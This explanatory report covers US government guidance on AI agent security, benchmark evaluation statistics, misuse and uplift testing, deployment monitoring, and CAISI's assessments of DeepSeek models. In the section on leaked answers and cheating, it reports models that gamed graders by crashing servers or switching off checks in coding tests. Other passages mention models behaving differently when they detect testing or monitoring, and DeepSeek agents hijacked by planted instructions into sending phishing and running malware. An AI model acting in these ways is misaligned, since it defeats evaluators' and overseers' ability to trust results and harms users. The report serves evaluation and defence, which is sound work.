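The most important rule on human approval is that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need it. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and several agents and a person to agree on those with high stakes.

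Agreement between agents may be a weaker check than it sounds, because agents built on the same model could all follow the same hidden instruction. Human approval also has limits. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An employee who has to approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them closely.

CISA and the NSA advise organisations to start small when adopting AI agents. An organisation should first consider whether it needs an agent at all, since it may be able to simplify or drop the task. If it goes ahead, it should begin in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or with restricted access, and give the agent more freedom only as evaluations support it. When the agent fails, the organisation should take some of that freedom back.

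The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also give detailed rules for high-stakes actions and note that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence. The rules are probably best read as protection for organisations that already use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies recommend.

### Guidance since May 2026

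Later documents have followed two lines, one on the agents that organisations run and the other on attackers who use AI.

On 20 May 2026, the NSA published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, about a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the weaknesses the agency identified include poor access controls and approval procedures, and limited logging. The protocol cannot enforce consent or privacy by itself, so each organisation that uses it must do so.

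The NSA also wrote that agentic systems bring risks that established defences "do not adequately address". Three weeks earlier, it and its allies had advised organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks. The two positions are compatible if organisations keep those frameworks and add new controls for agents, but a security team that read only one of the documents could misunderstand the advice.

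In June, the heads of the Five Eyes agencies (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the best AI models could soon outpace current defences, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reported the warning as a rare call to action. In October, the NSA, CISA and NIST published joint practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

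On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The attackers had used tools such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which AI agents automate stages of a break-in. According to CISA, these tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but faster and against more targets. Its advice is therefore mostly familiar: take systems off the public internet where possible, install security updates quickly, use login methods that resist phishing, and divide networks into separate parts. It adds a few measures aimed at automated attacks, such as watching for sudden bursts of activity and authorising named staff in advance to contain an intrusion.

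### What the advice adds to a control catalogue

The joint guidance on agents helps an organisation apply AC-06, NIST's least-privilege control, by recommending separate keys for each agent, credentials that expire and a check at every request. Each main section names the developers, vendors or operators who should act on it. An appendix lists the security measures an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent. Once those are in place, the guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks.

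The agencies list more than a hundred recommended practices for AI agents without ranking them, so a small utility with two security staff would have to decide for itself which to prioritise.

The guidance also has few measurable thresholds. Suppose a hospital lets an agent sort supplier invoices and later wants it to prepare payments. The agencies advise evaluating the agent before giving it more freedom, but they don't specify how many invoices it should sort correctly first, or at what error rate it should be restricted to sorting again. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable because an acceptable error rate depends on the task, but a few worked examples would have helped.

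There is also little evidence that the recommended steps work. The data guidance includes figures for the cost of poisoning a dataset but none for how much the defences reduce the risk, and the guidance on agents relies on scenarios. The agencies acknowledge part of the reason, writing that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

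CISA (2026) included an anonymous survey with its announcement of the agentic guidance. The survey may show what readers think of the document, but it can't confirm that they have followed the advice by changing their systems. Crowell & Moring advises companies to keep records of how they reduce the risks, because it expects compliance demands to grow through government procurement, foreign laws and NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative.

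Indirect evidence suggests that many organisations still neglect basic security measures. In September the NSA named unpatched systems, default settings and weak monitoring as openings for attackers who use AI, according to *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (Jamison, 2026). An organisation with those problems would need to fix them before it could benefit much from giving each of its agents a cryptographic identity.

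## How does NIST say benchmark tests should be run and reported?

NIST advises deciding what a test is for before choosing a benchmark, recording every setting that could change the score, and reporting the score with a margin of error. Most of this advice is in NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft that CAISI released on 30 January 2026. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. Both are voluntary and include some of the test methods that the joint guidance on agents leaves out.

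In an automated benchmark evaluation, software scores the model's answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended ones that a second language model grades. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends these tests particularly for organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, writes that they work best when the tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time.

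CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, was still citing the January text as the initial public draft. NAAIMES had just finished its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on CAISI's. The NAAIMES guide is for outside evaluators and is often more specific than CAISI's.

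### Choosing the objective and the benchmark

CAISI wants evaluators to start by writing down how they will use the result and which capability they want to measure. The use affects what to measure, since a buyer usually wants to know a model's typical performance, while someone assessing a serious risk may care more about its best or worst.

Next, the evaluator documents what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it measures the capability directly or by proxy. For example, if a hospital wants a model to answer nurses' questions about drug interactions, a benchmark of medical exam questions is a proxy, because nurses' questions may be less clear and complete than exam questions. The hospital could still use the benchmark to rule out weak models, but a high score would not justify a claim that the model is ready for use on the wards.

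NAAIMES adds that evaluators should read some of the questions themselves, check that the range of difficulty suits the models, and find out how well people do on the same test. Without a human score for comparison, it's hard to know whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive. The network also warns that evaluators who decide to automate may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

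### Running the test

The evaluator then designs a protocol, which covers the prompts, tools, settings and scoring. CAISI's principles for this stage include comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. These principles can conflict. The same prompt may suit one model and confuse another, so giving it to every model can make a comparison look fairer than it is.

NAAIMES deals with this conflict by separating scoring from prompting. The scoring rules should be the same for every model, but whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the question. A company that wants to know which model works best with its existing prompt should keep the prompt fixed. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adjust the prompt to each model, a process called capability elicitation.

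Testers can easily mislead themselves during elicitation. If a tester tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The tester should not look at the final set during tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb and matter less than the number of questions in each set.

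CAISI also emphasises documenting the settings. The table draws on NAAIMES for the most important ones.

| Setting | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Answers differ between runs, even at the setting that should make the model least random |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost |
| Provider | Two companies may serve the same model with different input limits or numerical precision |
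| Safeguards | A refusal may count as a failure, although the model could have done the task |
| Attempts per question | Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds gives a higher score than averaging the attempts |
| Internet access | The model may find the answers online |

Before a full run, evaluators should try a small one and compare the results with published scores. A large gap may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model. When a language model does the grading, people should grade a sample of the same answers as a check. Evaluators should keep complete logs and record which versions of the model and test code they used, so that others can trace how a score came about.

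### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, if the questions or answers were in the model's training data, its score may partly reflect memorization. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk.

NIST also distinguishes two problems that arise during the test: "solution contamination", in which a model obtains information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In CAISI's own logs, some models contaminated the test by looking up walkthroughs of hacking exercises online. Others gamed the grader by crashing a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw, or by switching off the checks in a coding test. Agents have more opportunities to do this because they can write and run code, so they can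 reach a high score in many ways that the test's designer never considered.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for cheating. NIST says each model received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark in question, examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a general category for anything new. NAAIMES recommends the same approach if people check a sample of the models' judgments. It also recommends isolating the test environment and turning off internet access unless the task needs it.

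If the hospital's model will search an online drug database in normal use, a test with the internet turned off doesn't measure how well it will perform with that database. Putting a copy of the database inside the test environment would be better, though it takes more work.

NIST has also begun testing models on data their developers have not seen. It announced this programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, beginning with a limited number of models and tasks. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because they will rest on few datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the test data sealed should prevent most leaks, but a model could still score well by exploiting a badly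 written scoring rule.

### Analysing and reporting the results

For the final stage, CAISI recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Claims should stay within what the test covered, so the hospital could report that a model answered 88% of a set of exam questions correctly, with the date, version and settings, but not that the model "gives correct drug advice 88% of the time".

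In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that CAISI should go further because accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a system is reliable. They drew on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail.

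CAISI's draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, think repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They point out that if an agent always fails on the same tasks, its operator can give those tasks to a person, which isn't possible if an agent with the same average score fails on different tasks each time. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and five runs cost five times as much as one, but the expense seems justified for an agent that acts without supervision.

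### Two kinds of accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) deals with an ambiguity in almost every benchmark score. A score of 60% could describe how the model does on the benchmark's own questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or it could be an estimate of how the model would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included, which NIST calls generalised accuracy. NIST explains that the two need different margins of error, and that evaluators often don't say which they mean.

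Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model attempts each one 10 times. Its chance of success per attempt is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. It should get about 450 of the 500 attempts right on the easier questions and about 150 of the 500 on the harder ones, for a total of about 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is the luck of each attempt:

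1. The variance of a single attempt is the chance of success times the chance of failure. This is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the harder ones, or 0.15 on average.
2. The score is an average of 1,000 attempts, so its variance is 0.15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00015.
3. The square root of this, the standard error, is about 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points.
4. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, which comes to about 2.4 points.

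For generalised accuracy, the questions are themselves a sample, and another hundred might have been easier or harder:

1. The model's chance of success is always 0.3 above or below the average of 0.6, so the variance between questions is 0.3² = 0.09.
2. The luck of the attempts adds to this. With 10 attempts per question, it adds 0.15 ÷ 10 = 0.015, for a total of 0.105.
3. The score averages 100 questions, so its variance is 0.105 ÷ 100 = 0.00105.
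4. The standard error is about 0.0324, or 3.24 points, and the 95% margin is about 6.4 points.

The model's accuracy is therefore 60%, give or take 2.4 points on these questions and 6.4 points on the wider class of questions. Treating the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 unrelated questions would give a margin of 3.0 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

The same arithmetic helps in planning a test. The table compares four designs for this model, all with the same mix of easier and harder questions.

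| Design | Total attempts | Margin for these questions | Margin for the wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 attempt each | 100 | 7.6 points | 9.6 points |
| 100 questions, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | 2.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 questions, 100 attempts each | 10,000 | 0.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.0 points |

Extra attempts at each question soon add little to the precision of the estimate for the wider class of questions. Going from 10 attempts per question to 100 costs ten times as much and narrows the margin of error by only half a point, while spreading the original 1,000 attempts over more questions halves it. But good questions are expensive to write, and an evaluator who runs each one only once can't tell whether the model answers it consistently.

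Splitting the benchmark, as the network advises, would also make the final score less precise here. If the evaluator used 75 of the 100 questions for tuning and kept 25 for the final score, the margin for the wider class would be nearly 13 points. A less precise score is still better than a precise one on questions that the evaluator had already tuned for, but the wide margin is a strong argument for larger benchmarks.

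The scoring rule can matter more than any of this. If a question counted as solved when at least one of the 10 attempts succeeded, the same model would score about 99%. A reader who saw only "60%" or "99%" could easily think the scores came from two different models.

### The mixed model

NIST's preferred way of estimating generalised accuracy is a generalised linear mixed model, a standard technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the equation for the chance *p* that an AI model answers a question correctly is:

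log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 for any values on the right. The term *a* represents the AI model's ability and is the same for every question. The term *b* varies by question, with positive values for easy questions and negative values for hard ones. It is called a "random" term because the analyst treats the questions as draws from a larger population and estimates how widely *b* varies across it, usually assuming a bell-shaped spread around zero. When several AI models take the same test, each has its own *a*, but they share the values of *b*.

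Defence testers use the same kind of equation when they can observe a system on only a few days but want to draw conclusions about other days. They give each day its own random term, as Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains.

In the example above, *a* is about 0.68, and *b* is about 1.52 for the easier questions and −1.52 for the harder ones. The model would have a 66% chance of correctly answering a question of middle difficulty, where *b* is zero, although its average score is 60%. The analyst therefore can't calculate accuracy from *a* alone and has to average over the whole range of questions. The example also breaks the usual assumption, because its questions form two clusters with nothing in between. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages do, but says that analysts can check some of them and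 that a failed check may reveal a problem with the benchmark.

NIST tried the method on results from 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks. When the method's assumptions fitted the data, its accuracy estimates were close to those from simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. The method also estimated each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, chemistry was hardest for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models.

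In another result that bears on the Princeton researchers' complaint, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time on the logic task, while more of the variation on the table task was between questions. Reporting only the averages would have hidden this difference.

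The margin for the wider class assumes that the benchmark is a fair sample of that class, and no statistical model can fix a biased choice of questions. If the benchmark contained only questions that earlier models had failed, the calculation would still produce a margin, but it would apply to unusually hard questions rather than the wider class.

### What the international network agreed and left open

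CAISI, whose predecessor helped found the network, hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the agreement reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the draft of AI 800-2.

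UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* repeats several points from CAISI's advice to set a clear objective, publish the methods, check the quality of the results and give the uncertainty. It also lists points that matter more for an international group. Evaluators should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, because its safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and state the main findings in terms that a non-specialist can follow.

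The members did not settle these five questions:

- whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the capability it measures could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money, staff and time are short
- how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, as opposed to the model alone

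By the time the network met in Seoul in July, individual institutes had published answers to three of these questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute recommends working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. Singapore's recommends testing complete systems in realistic environments and scoring them with a mixture of rules, language models and people.

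Each of these papers gives the view of a single institute, so they don't yet amount to agreement among institutes. In its July guide, the network says it is still an open question which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. This is a weakness because the guide is written for outside evaluators, who often have little money. The members plan to work on agents next.

### What automated benchmarks cannot show

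A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If one model gets 97 questions out of 100 right and another gets 98, a single question decides the ranking, and the answer key for that question may be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When they removed the affected tasks, nearly all the agents predicted their own success better than the original results had suggested. NAAIMES advises evaluators of the most capable models to check for saturation before choosing a benchmark.

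Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The network recommends reporting any case in which a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, and discussing how this might affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and researchers are still looking for a way to measure that. Adding more questions and attempts reduces only random error. A model that is more careful under test would shift every result in the same direction, and the margin of error would not include that shift.

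Results also depend heavily on the tools and resources that the evaluator supplies. A coding agent that can run its own program and read the error messages will usually do better than the same model writing code blind. NAAIMES cites British research on hacking tasks in which success rates rose when evaluators allowed more computation. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tools and computing budget. Someone with better tools or a larger budget might get more out of the same model, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, which makes it hard to use benchmarks to show that a model is safe.

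Automated benchmarks leave out the person using the system, so they can't measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separate draft from CAISI, covers uplift studies, which measure that help. The network's guide also excludes red-teaming and tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

NIST has drafted a four-stage method, NIST AI 200-2, for organisations to build their own evaluations when no existing benchmark suits them. Comments on this "TEVV-Athlon" framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The hospital could use such a method to build a test from its nurses' real questions and have its pharmacists write the answer key.

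## How are misuse, human uplift and behaviour after release assessed?

Developers assess misuse by identifying who might use a model to cause harm and testing the model on tasks those people would want help with. Researchers measure uplift by giving an AI system to one group of people and comparing their results with those of a group that works without it. After release, whoever runs the system has to monitor it. NIST's guidance on misuse and on uplift is still in draft, and its report on monitoring mostly lists unsolved problems.

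### Misuse risk and NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered NIST AI 800-1, deals with people who deliberately use a powerful general-purpose model to cause harm, for example by developing a chemical weapon or attacking a computer network. It leaves out accidents. The advice is voluntary and mainly addresses the company that first develops the model. It sets seven objectives:

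1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before developing it.
2. Plan how to manage those risks, including the time and resources this will take.
3. Protect the model from theft, if a stolen copy would be dangerous.
4. Measure the risk by testing the model and its safeguards.
5. Put adequate safeguards in place before release.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

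Assessment starts with "threat profiles", each of which names a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. One capability can appear in several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated flaw-finding for different ends. The developer has to write the profiles before training, so it predicts the model's abilities from similar models that people already use.

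For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what attackers can already do with existing models and other tools. This is reasonable for a single release, but if each new model adds only a little to the one before, every release may look acceptable while attackers' total ability rises a great deal. A developer could guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers can do with a search engine and no AI.

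The institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and paying for more precise tests if the results are unclear or worrying. Cheap tests can raise false alarms that disappear under more realistic conditions. Developers should get the best performance they can from the model, fine-tuning it if necessary, and then allow for attackers who might put in more effort.

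Safeguards need a separate test, in which a red team tries to get past them. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If real attackers would have more time or skill, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access or splitting the task into easier parts. When the real task would be too dangerous, the team attempts a substitute. The substitute should be no harder than the real task, so that failing at it is some evidence that the real task is also too hard.

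Developers weigh the results against their own risk tolerance, and the institute did not set a level of risk at which they must hold a model back. The firmest recommendation is that developers who rely on keeping a model secret should adjust or halt development if they can't protect it well enough from theft.

The document has not gone past its second draft. According to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), the first draft appeared in July 2024, and the institute revised it after feedback from more than 70 experts. The second draft came out in January 2025, the same month that Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had defined dual-use foundation models and supplied part of the institute's mandate. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025. NIST still lists the second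 draft among CAISI's news, with no final version. The document also rests on the National AI Initiative Act, which remains in force, so CAISI could still finish it.

### How an uplift trial works

CAISI has since turned to one part of the problem in SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which it released as an initial public draft on 24 November 2026. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

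The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI system, set both groups the same task and compare the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by the research organisation RAND, identifies several difficulties in applying this method to AI. The models change quickly, the comparison group's tools change too, and users vary in skill.

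Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps beginners break into a practice network. They should recruit people who have never attacked a network, because a trial with security professionals would measure how much the model helps experts. Someone who has hardly used a chatbot may get little help from the model, so the researchers might train the AI group first or balance the groups by experience with AI. They can't recruit real attackers, and a paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

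The task in a human uplift trial has to be harmless but require much the same skills as the harmful task it stands in for. Such a task is fairly easy to design for hacking but much harder for chemical and biological weapons, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that realistic imitation of an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical. The task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard, because the trial is unlikely to detect a difference if nearly everyone succeeds without AI or nearly everyone fails with it.

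An uplift study can use several kinds of comparison group. A group with no outside help shows the value of having any help. A group with internet search better shows what AI adds for someone who can already look things up, and a group with last year's model shows what the new release adds. Search engines now often put AI-written answers above the results, so researchers have to decide whether to block them. They also have to make sure nobody in the comparison group uses a chatbot on a phone.

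The simplest outcome to report is whether each participant got into the network, but this treats someone who completed nine of ten steps the same as someone who never started. Counting or timing completed steps uses more of the information. The researchers should choose the main outcome in advance, because with ten independent measures there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference by luck.

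### What 40 people in each group can show

Suppose the trial has 40 people in each group. Ten succeed without AI and 18 succeed with it.

1. The success rates are 10 ÷ 40 = 25% and 18 ÷ 40 = 45%, a difference of 20 percentage points.
2. The variances of the two rates are 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 = 0.0047 without AI and 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40 = 0.0062 with it.
3. They add up to 0.0109, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.104, or 10.4 points.
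4. The 95% margin is about 20 points, so the interval runs from about 0 to 40 points.

The result is compatible with an AI system that makes no difference and with one that more than doubles the success rate. Someone could accurately report that AI raised the number of successes by 80% or that the trial found no statistically significant effect, but neither statement would help much in deciding whether to release the model.

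The table shows how larger trials would do, assuming that the true success rates are 25% and 45%.

| People in each group | 95% interval for a 20-point difference | Chance that the trial finds a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 to 40 points | 48% |
| 80 | 6 to 34 points | 77% |
| 160 | 10 to 30 points | 97% |

A study with 40 people in each group would miss a real 20-point benefit about half the time. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, which is expensive if each needs weeks in a laboratory.

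A trial can also miss rare successes, which is a worse problem. If none of the 40 people in a group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. A trial in which everybody failed would therefore be much less reassuring than it sounds if the task might lead to mass casualties.

### How far the results carry over

Even a large trial covers only part of what an attacker has to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often requires physical equipment, a way to distribute the weapon or other steps where a model is of little use. Existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than the model. A trial could therefore find substantial uplift on one step without showing that a complete attack had become much more likely. A trial could also understate the danger, because volunteers work for a limited time and an attacker may have months.

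The result also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. A trial with safeguards on measures how much the product helps an ordinary user, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could do with a stolen or modified copy. The institute suggests red-teaming models both ways, and the same distinction is useful in these trials.

Results also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 trial by Active Site, language models did not give novices an uplift in laboratory biology. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This was a reason for the result other than the obvious one, that novices lacked tacit knowledge (the practical skill people acquire only by doing the work). Models from 2026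 gave more accurate advice.

So the 2025 result is poor evidence about the models now on sale. The reanalysis doesn't show that novices would succeed today either, since a person can receive correct instructions and still ruin the experiment. Only a new trial could show whether they would succeed, and developers would probably have released better models by the time its results were published.

### DualChem and the AI Technology Evaluation

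Benchmarks are much faster to repeat than trials. Two recent projects try to make benchmarks harder to game by withholding the questions from developers.

DualChem, released on 28 October 2026, is a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISI under a research agreement. Its 600 questions cover subjects including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale chose realistic questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

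Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of a question's sensitivity often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

Answering may be reasonable, because most people who ask about chemistry have ordinary reasons. The more worrying finding is that models did not refuse more often when they rated the risk as high and the benefit as low, which Scale's researchers had expected them to do.

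Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the project aimed to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. But DualChem is a benchmark, so it measures only whether a model answers correctly, not whether a novice could ask the right questions or act on the answers.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) uses withheld data to test models in many fields. Outside organisations supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their problems without publishing the data, and developers can compare their models with others under the same conditions.

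When NIST (2026) set out its road map on 24 July, the programme had three tests and results from one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data. It has not set dates for the four phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. It plans a public leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score.

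In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. That is sensible for a new programme, but the first results may cover convenient tasks better than important ones. Sealed data also gives less protection if a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, because the developer gradually learns from the scores which changes raise them.

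### Monitoring after release

Evaluators choose the conditions for all these tests. After release, people ask unexpected questions, companies update their software, and models connect to tools that nobody tested with them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what organisations can do about this. It draws on three CAISI workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants, and a review of 87 papers.

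They divide monitoring into six categories. The table gives the question each one addresses and one of the difficulties that participants or researchers raised.

| Category | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare with are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
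| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users, and is its output good? | Usage data doesn't reliably show what people intended |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A harm spread over thousands of people may not appear in any incident report |

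Of the problems that affect every category, the most basic is the lack of trusted standards. One participant said it's "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". This is awkward for federal agencies, because OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires them to do continuous monitoring.

A developer may also not know what its customers do with a model, and the customers can't see how the developer built it. Sharing logs would help, but they may contain personal data, and a company has little reason to publish evidence of its own failures. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor their use centrally or take them back.

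The staff time needed for monitoring is another obstacle. If a hospital's nurses asked an AI assistant about drugs, its pharmacists might check 100 randomly chosen answers a week. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the pharmacists would still have a 37% chance of finding no errors in a given week. The hospital could check more answers or use a second model to flag suspicious ones, but then someone would have to check the second model. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human checks, who should do the monitoring and how often as open questions.

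Their evidence is better at showing that these problems exist than at ranking them. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the literature. They suggest researchers may have neglected the subject, but the difference could also reflect who attended the workshops. At the largest, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers, and only about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems. The literature search ended in June 2025, so it misses more than a year of experience with agents.

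AI 800-4 is a finished report, but it does not recommend a procedure for organisations to adopt. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among future activities but gives no date for new guidance.

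## What has the government found when it tested AI models?

CAISI has found that the leading Chinese models it tested in 2026 trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, depending on the model and the skills tested. It also found that these Chinese models readily help develop cyberattacks. Its published assessments cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and models that were about to become open-weight.

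### DeepSeek in September 2025

In the first of these assessments, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models' lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

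The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

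In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reported no security tests this time.

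V4 Pro did well on exam-style questions. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and between 96% and 97% on three sets of mathematics problems. It did much worse elsewhere:

- On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.
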